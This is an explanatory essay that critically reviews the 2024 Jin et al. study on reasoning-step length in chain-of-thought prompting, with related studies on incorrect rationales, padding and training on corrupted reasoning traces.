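# Longer reasoning steps and incorrect rationales in chain-of-thought prompting: the 2024 study by Jin and colleagues

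## How the study lengthened the reasoning in prompts, and what happened to accuracy

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, claimed that the length of that reasoning matters more than its correctness. They added steps to the reasoning in the worked examples that such prompts usually contain, and accuracy rose on most of their tests. Shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy, and examples containing a mistake still helped.

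The technique goes back to a 2022 paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight examples before a maths question. Each example had a question, a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the reasoning is that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. A large enough model follows the pattern and writes out its reasoning for the new question too. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 17.9% with plain question-and-answer examples to 56.9% with examples that included reasoning.

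A demonstration is a worked example in a prompt, and its rationale is the reasoning inside it. The generated chain is what the model then writes for the new question. Jin and colleagues edited rationales. Because the model's answer comes at the end of the generated chain, a longer rationale presumably helps by changing how the model works through the new question.

Few-shot prompts include a few demonstrations, and zero-shot prompts include none. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that a model will produce a chain without demonstrations if the prompt adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. Adding that sentence raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Two common kinds of few-shot prompt are Manual-CoT and Auto-CoT. In Manual-CoT, people write the demonstrations. In Auto-CoT, a program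 sorts the test questions into clusters, picks a varied handful, and has the language model write the rationales by zero-shot reasoning.

The idea that demonstrations with more steps work better also predates the study. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, counted each line of text as a step and picked the eight training examples with the most lines. On GSM8K these averaged 9.0 steps, against 3.4 for the usual hand-written set, and accuracy with text-davinci-002 rose from 48.1% to 55.4%. Fu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of prompt length. Eight demonstrations of nine steps each scored 58.5%, while twenty-four of three steps each, the same 72 steps in total, scored 51%. A prompt with 50% more characters but only 59 steps scored 57%. That last difference is weak evidence because it is only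 three questions out of 200, although the same comparison on a noisier dataset, MathQA, gave 42.5% against 31%.

This method doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. A problem that takes nine lines to solve is usually harder, and hard examples may work well for reasons that have little to do with length. Jin and colleagues improved on this design by keeping the question the same and rewriting its rationale.

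Jin and colleagues ran their tests on eight datasets. MultiArith, GSM8K, AQuA, SingleEq and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The other two are artificial puzzles, one about joining the last letters of several names and one about keeping track of a coin. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, and the main scores are averages over three runs.

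### What counted as a step

To lengthen a rationale, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite it to include extra kinds of reasoning, of which they describe five. They illustrate all five on one question. A coin is heads up. Jeff does not flip it, Jen flips it, Giselle flips it, and Noel does not. Is it still heads up? (Yes, since two flips cancel out.)

- **Think about the word.** The rationale picks out the key terms (coin, heads up, flip) and explains them.
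- **Read the question again.** It restates the question: a coin starts heads up and only Jen and Giselle flip it, so which way up is it now?
- **Repeat the state.** It notes which side is up as it goes through the people.
- **Self-verification.** Before answering, it checks what a sensible answer would look like. A coin has two sides, so the answer has to be yes or no.
- **Make an equation.** Heads becomes 1 and tails becomes −1. The coin starts at 1, each flip changes the sign, and the result is 1.

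Jin and colleagues count each strategy as one added step. They state this assumption in the published paper but don't mention it in an earlier preprint. Explaining three separate words counts as one step, and so does a single remark about possible answers. Following the coin past four people also counts as one step, though it takes at least four sentences. The number of added steps in this study therefore has no fixed relation to the number of added words or inferences.

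Jin and colleagues also do not explain how they added more than five steps with only five strategies. Their accuracy plots run to six added steps for the eight datasets and to ten for a comparison between models, so the researchers must have either repeated some strategies or split them up during rewriting. They do not give the order in which they added the strategies either, so a jump in accuracy between two added steps and three could be due to the particular strategy added at that point.

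A bigger problem is the claim that the expansion added no new information and so changed only the number of steps. The coin example makes this hard to accept. The restated question has already dropped Jeff and Noel, who do not affect the answer. Writing down the coin's side after each turn solves the problem one move at a time. The equation is a method that works for every question of this type.

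The longer demonstrations in the full prompts, which Jin and colleagues print in their appendix, also add procedure. One about children on a bus introduces an unknown x and solves x + 5 − 63 = 14. A last-letters demonstration works out in advance that four names must give four letters, which can be used to check the answer. In a strict sense none of this is new, since a competent reader could derive it all from the question, but the same is true of any correct solution to a maths problem. A model that copies a good procedure may do better whatever the procedure's length.

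GPT-4's part in the rewriting further complicates the comparison. It is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, and in Auto-CoT the original rationales come from a model's own unedited zero-shot attempts, so the lengthened rationales may just be better written. Having GPT-4 rewrite the originals at their original length would have been a useful control. Who writes the rationales can matter a great deal. When Wei and colleagues had three people write rationales for the same coin-flip demonstrations, the accuracy of LaMDA, another Google model, ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%. On GSM8K, accuracy differed by only about three points across the same three writers, so the effect depends on the task.

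A zero-shot prompt contains no rationale to edit, so Jin and colleagues kept the usual "step by step" instruction and added "you must think more steps" to the end. They do not report how much longer the generated chains became, either here or in the few-shot tests, although they mention that the model's responses followed the patterns in the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues had found that, with their own prompts, demonstrations with more steps led to generated chains with more steps.

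### Accuracy before and after

Each pair below gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent with the original prompt and then with the lengthened one.

| Dataset | Zero-shot chain of thought | Manual-CoT | Auto-CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 91.5 → 95.2 | 93.5 → 97.0 | 94.0 → 97.2 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 → 76.1 | 64.7 → 70.1 | 65.8 → 78.8 |
| AQuA | 55.6 → 62.1 | 55.0 → 62.5 | 65.0 → 64.0 |
| SingleEq | 87.4 → 87.4 | 92.1 → 89.0 | 92.0 → 92.7 |
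| SVAMP | 80.0 → 80.0 | 82.3 → 85.2 | 81.9 → 83.7 |
| StrategyQA | 58.3 → 72.6 | 65.3 → 68.9 | 65.3 → 70.3 |
| Last letters | 69.0 → 69.0 | 75.0 → 77.8 | 73.5 → 71.2 |
| Coin flip | 93.0 → 97.0 | 92.7 → 97.3 | 93.0 → 99.0 |

Accuracy rises in 18 of the 24 comparisons, does not change in three and falls in three. With Manual-CoT, it falls by 3.1 points on SingleEq. With Auto-CoT, it falls by 1.0 point on AQuA and 2.3 on last letters. Jin and colleagues' statement that reasoning improves in all datasets is therefore too strong, though the overall trend is clearly upward. The largest gains are on StrategyQA and GSM8K. On GSM8K, accuracy rises by 13.0 points with Auto-CoT, 12.0 with the zero-shot prompt and 5.4 with Manual-CoT.

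The average gain was largest in the zero-shot setting, at about 5.1 points, against 3.4 for Manual-CoT and 3.3 for Auto-CoT. It came from one extra clause in the instruction, with no demonstrations. In one respect this is the cleanest evidence in the study, because the clause adds no equations or word meanings. But the wording of an instruction can itself change a model's accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tried different wordings on MultiArith with text-davinci-002 and got 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 70.3% when the model was to think "like a detective" step by step, and 57.5% with just "Let's think". That model was older and weaker, but a twelve-point shift from rewording would not have been unusual for it. Testing a clause of similar length that did not ask for more steps would have helped to show whether the gain came from the longer reasoning or from the change in wording.

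The three unchanged results are a little strange. In the published table, the averages under the two instructions match to the second decimal on SingleEq (87.43) and SVAMP (79.99), but the margins differ. On SVAMP, the margin is ±1.41 with the original instruction and ±0.18 with the new one. Averages over three separate runs rarely agree so exactly, and Jin and colleagues do not comment on the match.

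The few-shot columns report scores from whichever number of added steps worked best on each dataset, and Jin and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for choosing that number. If they chose it on the same questions that produced the score, the lengthened prompts had an unfair advantage, because the best of several scores was compared with a single score for the original prompts. As a rough estimate, if six settings are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point, the best of the six will look about 1.3 points better than it really is, on average.

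A bias of that size could explain the 0.7-point gain on SingleEq with Auto-CoT and much of the 1.8-point gain on SVAMP, but it is far too small to explain the 13-point gain on GSM8K. The usual remedy is a validation set, and Fu and colleagues had set aside 200 training questions per dataset as one. The margins in the published table, at most half a point for the lengthened prompts, reflect variation between runs and do not account for the error introduced by picking the best setting.

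Selection also makes the three falls more telling. If the best number of added steps still scores below the original prompt, then every number they tried scored below it. (The exception would be if a single number had to serve both Manual-CoT and Auto-CoT on a given dataset, which the description leaves open.)

Jin and colleagues call the relationship between steps and accuracy linear. They support this with eight small plots, but give no fitted line, slope or correlation coefficient. The vertical axes cover narrow ranges, roughly 82 to 85 for SVAMP and 92 to 96 for MultiArith, so a change of a point or two looks steep. A linear rise could not continue for long on tasks where accuracy already starts above 90%, and Jin and colleagues write in their introduction that the correlation holds "within certain limits". *When More Is Less*, a later paper on chain-of-thought length, reports that accuracy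 first rises with length and then declines. The plots support little more than the conclusion that accuracy mostly rose over the range Jin and colleagues tried.

### Shorter rationales and other models

Jin and colleagues also tested whether removing steps lowers accuracy. They picked two neighbouring sentences of a rationale at random and had GPT-4 merge them as concisely as possible without losing information. Accuracy fell to about the level of zero-shot chain of thought, which is still much higher than the model's accuracy without any written reasoning. The exact values are uncertain because the results are presented as a bar chart.

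Jin and colleagues write that they compressed the baseline demonstrations, before any lengthening. If so, a drop to the zero-shot level can be no larger than the original few-shot prompts' lead over zero-shot chain of thought. In the main table, that lead is only 0.6 points (Manual-CoT) or 1.7 points (Auto-CoT) on GSM8K, and there is no lead on the coin puzzle. It is larger on other datasets, up to 9.4 points on AQuA with Auto-CoT and 7 points on StrategyQA. "A notable decline" to the zero-shot level can therefore describe only some of the datasets.

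Merging sentences shortens the wording as well as reducing the number of steps. Fu and colleagues compared two GSM8K prompts with 72 steps each, one averaging 74 characters per step and the other 36. The prompt with shorter steps scored 51.0%, compared with 58.5% for the other, so shorter wording can lower accuracy even when no steps are removed. The merging also may not have preserved the reasoning. In Jin and colleagues' illustration of compressed coin rationales, two of the five end in a wrong answer, one with "No" and one with −1.

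In an older experiment, Wei and colleagues had one of their authors rewrite the rationales in a deliberately concise style and tested them on LaMDA. Accuracy fell from 14.3% to 11.1% on GSM8K but rose slightly on three easier sets of word problems, for instance from 36.7% to 38.7% on SVAMP. Shorter rationales seem to have reduced accuracy only on the harder problems. This fits the 2024 study's claim that complex tasks gain more from long reasoning than simple ones do, and is some evidence against the idea that shortening is harmful in itself.

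The last of these experiments compared three OpenAI models on GSM8K, with up to ten added steps. The weakest at the start, text-davinci-002, gained the most. Jin and colleagues say that GPT-4, the strongest, had the highest tolerance, meaning that its accuracy never fell. This implies that the other models did get worse after some number of steps, which is another reason to doubt a linear relationship.

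Starting accuracy explains the comparison between models more simply than model size, which is the explanation Jin and colleagues give. A model that starts low has more room to improve, and one that starts near the top can hardly show a gain. The same ceiling complicates the claim about simple and complex tasks. GSM8K gained far more than SingleEq, as the claim predicts, but with few-shot prompts GSM8K started at about 65% and SingleEq at 92%. The coin puzzle fits neither explanation well, because it is about as simple as a task can be and started at 93%, yet it still gained six points with Auto-CoT.

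## What happened when the worked examples contained errors

Jin and colleagues tested whether demonstrations have to be correct by putting a mistake into them. They print three of the altered demonstrations. In the arithmetic one, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the equation 10 + 38 = 48 becomes 10 + 8 = 48. The mistake is one missing digit, the total is still right, and the next line gives the correct sum: "They have 10 + 38 = 48 books together."

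The other two mistakes are more serious because their demonstrations end in a wrong answer, unlike the arithmetic one. In a demonstration about taking a taxi from Tokyo to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the reasoning is that the sea separates the two places, "so you can take a taxi there". The other correctly lists the last letters of Tim, Candace, Cecil and Misael and gives the total as four, but then has "mel" as the answer.

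Jin and colleagues report that errors in the worked examples had minimal effect on arithmetic. On logic problems like the coin puzzle, they report that one wrong result often disrupted the whole chain of thought. They attribute the arithmetic result to the model picking up the pattern of the reasoning more than any single calculation. They show the accuracies only in a bar chart with a scale from 0 to 100 and no printed values, so small differences are hard to read.

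The printed examples suggest another explanation for the difference between tasks. The arithmetic example still reaches the correct answer despite its mistake, while the mistakes in the other two change the conclusion. Accuracy on arithmetic might also have fallen if the example had ended with the wrong total of 49 books for Joan and Tom. Jin and colleagues do not print the altered coin demonstration, so it is unclear which kind of mistake it contained.

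Some of the supposedly correct demonstrations may also have had errors. In the appendix, the ordinary taxi demonstration concludes that you can't take a taxi there, then ends with "The answer is yes." In the main text, it ends correctly. If Jin and colleagues used the appendix version, their StrategyQA test compared two prompts that both contained a wrong answer.

The main problem is that the test cannot show whether incorrect rationales need to be long to work. The abstract states that they work "if they maintain the requisite length of inference", but Jin and colleagues ran the test only at the number of added steps that had worked best on each dataset. They therefore compared long correct rationales with long incorrect ones, and would have needed to test short incorrect rationales too to check whether length matters.

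### Altered numbers at two lengths

Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment that comes closer to this comparison, although they designed it to test whether the questions in the demonstrations matter. They changed the numbers in the GSM8K and MultiArith demonstrations and measured accuracy with and without added steps.

| Dataset and method | Correct numbers: original → steps added | Altered numbers: original → steps added |
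| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Auto-CoT | 65.8 → 78.8 (+13.0) | 63.5 → 75.2 (+11.7) |
| GSM8K, Manual-CoT | 64.7 → 70.1 (+5.4) | 62.1 → 69.6 (+7.5) |
| MultiArith, Auto-CoT | 94.0 → 97.2 (+3.2) | 92.5 → 95.7 (+3.2) |
| MultiArith, Manual-CoT | 93.5 → 97.0 (+3.5) | 92.9 → 96.6 (+3.7) |

The added steps helped about as much with altered numbers as with correct ones. On GSM8K the gain was slightly smaller with Auto-CoT and slightly larger with Manual-CoT, but the scores without added steps vary by one or two points between runs, so I wouldn't treat either difference as meaningful. Long demonstrations with altered numbers also beat short correct ones, by 9.4 points with Auto-CoT and 4.9 with Manual-CoT. This is the study's best support for the idea that length can outweigh correctness.

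The alterations were much more drastic than a missing digit. In the one example that Jin and colleagues print, Wendy originally uploads 45 pictures, puts 27 into one album and divides the rest among 9 others, which gives 2 per album. In the altered question, she uploads 66 pictures and puts 89 of them into the first album, which is impossible. The numbers in the altered rationale don't match the question and are inconsistent with each other. It starts from 54 pictures, takes away 27, has 12 left, divides them among 6 albums and gets 7 in each, but the recorded answer is still 2.

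Even with the wrong numbers, the rationale still uses the right method: it subtracts the pictures in the first album and divides the remainder among the other albums. Strategies such as restating the question or setting up an equation can also be useful examples when their numbers are wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the benefit of the added steps did not depend much on correct numbers. Because the longer demonstrations also contained more procedure, it does not show that the benefit came from length. Jin and colleagues print no altered demonstration with added steps, so it is unclear whether they altered the numbers in those steps.

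GSM8K is a poor dataset for measuring how much the correctness of demonstrations affects GPT-3.5's performance. The model did almost as well on it without demonstrations as with correct ones of the original length, so introducing errors would take away little benefit.

### Relevance and coherence

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), tested text-davinci-002, a model that depended far more on its demonstrations. On 800 GSM8K questions, it scored 15.4% when the demonstrations had answers but no rationales and 48.5% when they had valid rationales, so bad rationales could have lowered accuracy a lot.

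Wang and colleagues rewrote every rationale by hand so that it no longer led to its answer. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts 6, which has no basis in the problem, to reach 39. Accuracy with such rationales was 39.5%.

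Wang and colleagues describe invalid rationales as keeping over 80% of the performance. That is right for the raw score, but the raw score includes points the model gets without any rationale. Valid rationales added 33.1 points and invalid ones added 24.1, or about 73% as much. Validity therefore mattered, but most of the benefit did not depend on it.

They proposed two other factors, relevance and coherence. A rationale is relevant if it uses the numbers in the question and is about the same people, things and problem. It is coherent if no step relies on a later one. The invalid chocolate rationale is relevant because it starts from 32 and 42 and is about Leah and her sister, and it is coherent because each step appears to follow from the one before.

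Wang and colleagues removed coherence by shuffling the numbers and phrases in valid rationales. They removed relevance by swapping in random numbers and wording from another problem, so the chocolate question came with a rationale about how much hair Patricia needs to grow. They repeated the tests on three other models. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Rationales | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
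| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Text-davinci-002 did worse with irrelevant rationales than with none. Length can't explain this, because the rationale about Patricia's hair is about 50% longer than the valid one about chocolates, and shuffling a rationale barely changes its length. So length alone is not enough to make a demonstration useful, at least for the first three models.

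The irrelevant demonstrations also have the wrong final answer. For example, the rationale about hair given for the chocolate question ends in 21, but the correct answer is 39. Seven of the eight invalid demonstrations end in the right answer, so the wrong answers may explain part of the gap in accuracy between 39.5% and 11.0%. Accuracy was 32.8% when Wang and colleagues changed only the wording and kept the right numbers and answer, and 27.5% when they changed only the numbers.

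Flan-PaLM was the exception, as none of the changes to the rationales affected its performance much. Google had already trained this version of PaLM on chain-of-thought examples for arithmetic. Wang and colleagues conclude that bad demonstrations reduce a model's performance less when it has already learned more about the task. On this view, the demonstrations mainly bring out an ability that the model already has.

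In the 2024 study, the missing digit in Joan's sum leaves both relevance and coherence intact. Wendy's altered album problem has irrelevant numbers but relevant wording. Irrelevant numbers lowered the score of text-davinci-002 by 21.0 points and that of text-davinci-003 by only 7.3. The 2024 results are consistent with this trend towards smaller drops in later models, as irrelevant numbers lowered GPT-3.5-turbo-1106's score on GSM8K by between 0.5 and 3.6 points.

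### Why some errors do far more harm

Because GSM8K may be too easy and too familiar, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tried invalid rationales on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human. They used one OpenAI model, Codex, with three demonstrations per task. In one invalid rationale, "not not True" becomes "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. In another, today's date is a year before tomorrow's. All the invalid rationales still end in the correct answer.

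Averaged over the tasks, prompts with invalid rationales performed almost as well as prompts with valid ones and better than prompts without rationales, though results on individual tasks varied a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in at least three of other researchers' published prompts for these tasks, so some earlier results for "correct" demonstrations came from prompts that contained errors. One of these prompts gives −61 × −3 as 123 instead of 183.

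Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, got a very different result with GPT-3.5-turbo-0613. One of their tasks was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In a correct rationale for 86 + 57, adding 6 and 7 gives 13 in base 10, then subtracting 9 gives the digit 4, and 1 is carried to the next column. Zhou and colleagues left the question, the correct steps and the final answer unchanged, but inserted wrong steps between the correct ones, such as "13 + 8 = 21" straight after the 13.

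The original rationales had eight steps and gave 46.4% accuracy. Inserting two, four and six wrong steps lowered accuracy to 23.2%, 10.1% and 6.0%. The last figure is below the 7.2% that the model scored without any demonstrations. Accuracy fell as the rationales grew from 8 steps to 14, which is a counterexample to the claim that incorrect rationales work if they are long enough. Inserting true but irrelevant remarks, such as that the Earth has five oceans, did less damage. Six of them lowered accuracy to 26.6%.

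The number of errors explains part of the disagreement, since six wrong steps out of 14 are a lot more than one wrong digit. But two wrong steps were enough to halve accuracy, and they look as harmless as the mistake in Joan's sum because the next correct step doesn't use their results.

I think the more important difference is what the model had to learn from the demonstrations. GPT-3.5 could already solve most GSM8K problems without them but could hardly add in base 9, so the base 9 rationales had to teach the method. A model that can't already use the method can't easily distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. Google's Gemini-Pro, a stronger model, was no more robust. Its base 9 accuracy rose from 12.7% without demonstrations to 88.0% with clean ones, but fell by 66.8 points when each rationale contained four wrong steps.

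Another test by Zhou and colleagues fits this explanation. They kept the base-9 rationales correct but attached them to the wrong questions, and GPT-3.5 still scored 34.5%. These rationales didn't match the numbers in their questions, but they showed the method correctly.

The need for a method can't fully explain these results, though. On puzzles about family relations, error-free demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 40.0% to 45.7%, but demonstrations with four wrong steps out of nine lowered it to 28.3%. Enough errors can apparently mislead a model even on a task where correct examples help it little.

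The number of faulty demonstrations also matters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, swapped plus with minus and times with divide in GSM8K rationales, and shifted the dates in rationales for a date task. Accuracy hardly changed with four or five such demonstrations, but fell by half on both tasks with 40. Most studies that found invalid reasoning harmless used between three and eight demonstrations, which may have been too few to override what the model had already learned.

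Yang and colleagues also tested the coin puzzle. Accuracy stayed fairly stable as they added demonstrations with a false rationale and a correct answer, but it dropped sharply as they added ones with a correct rationale and the wrong answer, because the model learned to swap yes and no. If the altered coin demonstrations in the 2024 study ended in wrong answers, as the taxi and last-letters ones did, this could explain why accuracy fell more on the coin puzzle than on arithmetic. However, Yang and colleagues saw the effect clearly only with many demonstrations.

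*A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern in a theoretical analysis of a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models. On a task with one intermediate value and one final value, random noise in the demonstrations' intermediate values did more harm than noise in the final ones. The two findings are compatible because random noise in the answers can average out over many examples, while the errors from turning every yes into a no cannot.

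In other cases, errors may do little harm because the model barely uses the demonstrations. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that the Qwen2.5 models did about as well on maths problems without demonstrations as with them. Replacing half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" did not hurt the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B did gain from demonstrations. So if a test finds that errors do not hurt a recent model, it may show only that the model ignored the demonstrations.

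Errors can even help if the prompt labels them as errors. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a correct explanation and a "wrong explanation" for each example, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% to 79.0%. The prompts in the 2024 study did not label the wrong steps.

### Errors in training data

All of these experiments put the errors into a prompt, and tolerance of errors there may not carry over to fine-tuning. A prompt leaves the model unchanged, and its few examples influence the answer alongside everything the model learned before. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters on thousands of examples, and the model then answers without demonstrations.

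Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions (traces) written by a reasoning model. They then repeated the training with traces they had damaged in various ways. The scores below are average accuracies on four sets of maths problems.

| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (the model before this training) | 56.7 |
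| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong answers preserved about two-thirds of the gain. The loss of 3.2 points is uncertain because most of it comes from one small test, the 2024 AIME competition, where accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of three problems out of 30. A trace with a wrong answer can also contain many correct steps, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn equally well from reasoning that is wrong throughout.

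Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the traces matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The result for fully corrupted digits limits this conclusion. A model trained on traces with 30% of the digits intact still learned something useful, but one trained with none intact lost nearly all the ability it had started with. A few bad examples in a prompt had never caused such a loss. Presumably the training taught the model to write random numbers.

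The results for shuffled and replaced steps resemble Wang and colleagues' findings on coherence and relevance. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, even though the model trained on shuffled traces wrote longer responses than the one trained on intact traces. Replacing the steps with others from unrelated problems kept the traces about the same length but left the model 12.2 points worse than before training. The final write-up of each solution was still correct in both cases.

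Errors in some rationales seem to matter less if the pattern of reasoning stays the same. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to introduce errors into a quarter of the human-written training rationales without changing that pattern. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.7 points lower than with the full set of human rationales.

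The most direct check on length in training is *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026). They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that need up to 15 operations. Models trained on traces from other problems still answered 82% of new problems correctly, mostly because short problems were easy enough without a valid trace. On problems with 15 operations they scored 19.9%, against 98.8% for a model trained on the right traces. Puduppully and colleagues then chose mismatched traces with the same number of operations as the correct ones. Accuracy on the 15-operation problems was 19.2%, so matching the length brought no improvement.

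## Whether the length or the content of the extra text does the work

Longer demonstrations could raise accuracy for at least three reasons. One is that a language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a longer chain means more processing before the answer. If this explains the gain, meaningless padding of the same length should help about as much as reasoning does.

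Longer reasoning may also help because the added text contains facts, intermediate results or checks that the model can use. If this is the reason, padding should have no effect, and a shorter text should work just as well if it keeps all the reasoning.

A long demonstration could also cue the model to work more carefully, so that it copies the demonstration's thoroughness when it answers the new question. In that case, a plain instruction to be thorough might work as well, and the gain should disappear if the model cannot write its own reasoning.

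Padding tests only part of what extra computation could do. A transformer passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers, so a row of dots adds positions that are processed in parallel but doesn't allow a longer sequence of steps that depend on each other. For that, the model has to generate tokens that record intermediate results and then use them as input, and those tokens have content. If padding doesn't help, length alone isn't enough, but a chain of thought could still help by allowing more sequential steps.

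### Short and long answers with the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested the 2024 claim directly. They object that changing the demonstrations, as Jin and colleagues did, also changes what the model writes.

In the first part of their study, they did not change the prompt. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired short answers with answers from the same model that were at least 1.5 times as long. Both answers in a pair had to follow the same plan. A Qwen model judged whether they did, and Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked 6,065 of the pairs. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the long answers were on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 95% intervals in brackets.

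| Models | Qwen as judge | Opus as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For most reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference. The exception is a family of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe did not show the effect, so it seems specific to DeepSeek's models. Wang and Reid write that changing the judge only sharpened the pattern, but the result for non-reasoning models moved by almost three points and became negative.

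The GSM8K results are closer to those of the 2024 study, so the two studies disagree less than the MATH-500 results suggest. On GSM8K, longer answers were 7.9 points more accurate for Mistral-7B, a non-reasoning model, and 4.6 points more accurate for a small Qwen model with its reasoning mode off. GPT-3.5 was also a non-reasoning model, and some of its largest improvements were on GSM8K.

Wang and Reid also had a model label the content of the extra text without telling it which answer was correct. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the long answer won than when it lost. Checking was more common in wins, both for the DeepSeek family and for other reasoning models. One of Jin and colleagues' strategies restated the question and another checked the answer. If the same pattern held for GPT-3.5, checking would have helped more than restating. This is only a correlation, though,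 and a model may be more likely to run a successful check when its answer is already right.

### Rewritten reasoning and padding

In the second part, Wang and Reid had language models rewrite existing reasoning in concise and verbose forms. For a problem about toys, the concise version is three lines of arithmetic, starting with 6 + 8 = 14, and the verbose version describes the same sums in full sentences. They masked the numbers, placed the text after the question, and had the model complete "The answer is". Because the model could not write its own reasoning, more careful written work could not have caused any gain.

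They tested four models on eight benchmarks, seven of them from the 2024 study. Two validators checked whether a rewrite preserved the original reasoning. One was a program that compared the calculations and worked only on maths, and the other was a language model. The verbose version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark under at least one validator, typically by 1 to 4 points under the language-model validator.

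The count of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 20 of the combinations had two chances to come out positive. If there were no real effect and the two validators were independent, about 21 of the 32 combinations would come out positive by chance. The results under the language-model judge alone are more informative. The 95% interval is entirely above zero in 15 combinations, entirely below zero in six, and includes zero in the other 11. On the coin puzzle, one Qwen model gained 16.4 points from verbose text and another lost 20.6.

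The validators also influenced the size of the gains, which were three to four times larger with the program than with the language model. The program rejected more of the verbose rewrites, and the language model rejected more of the concise ones. The language-model judge agreed only moderately with a stronger model (a kappa of 0.586, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge, the main rewriter and three of the four tested models were from the Qwen family.

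Another problem is that masking the numbers removes more of the content from the concise text. Without its numbers, "6 + 8 = 14" shows only that something was added, while the verbose version still describes someone buying toys and giving some away. The two texts therefore differed in content when given to the model, even though they had matched when the validators compared the reasoning. In a follow-up with what Wang and Reid call maximum redaction, the advantage of verbose text roughly tripled. They take this as evidence for the value of well-written prose, but it could also just reflect the greater loss of content from the concise text.

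The padding experiment is more convincing because it kept the numbers except those in the final step. Wang and Reid started from correct GSM8K solutions. They gave six models either a concise version of about 19 words, the same version padded to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text, or a fuller explanation of about 139 words. The differences are in percentage points.

| Model | Padded minus concise | Fuller explanation minus padded |
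| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Wang and Reid conclude that padding recovers none of the benefit. This is about right for five of the models, but Mistral-7B got roughly a sixth of its gain from padding alone. They also describe the padded text as equal in length to their longest explanation, which averaged 285 words. The padded text is only 119 words long, so it is fairer to compare it with the 139-word version.

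Most of the benefit came from very little text. Even the 19-word solutions raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over no reasoning. In another test, cutting a model's own 300-word reasoning to about 27 words did not detectably lower accuracy, although a sample of 300 questions could easily miss a loss of a few points. Changing one correct step to a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. That is far more than GPT-3.5 lost from a mistake in a demonstration, presumably because this mistake was in the reasoning for the question being answered.

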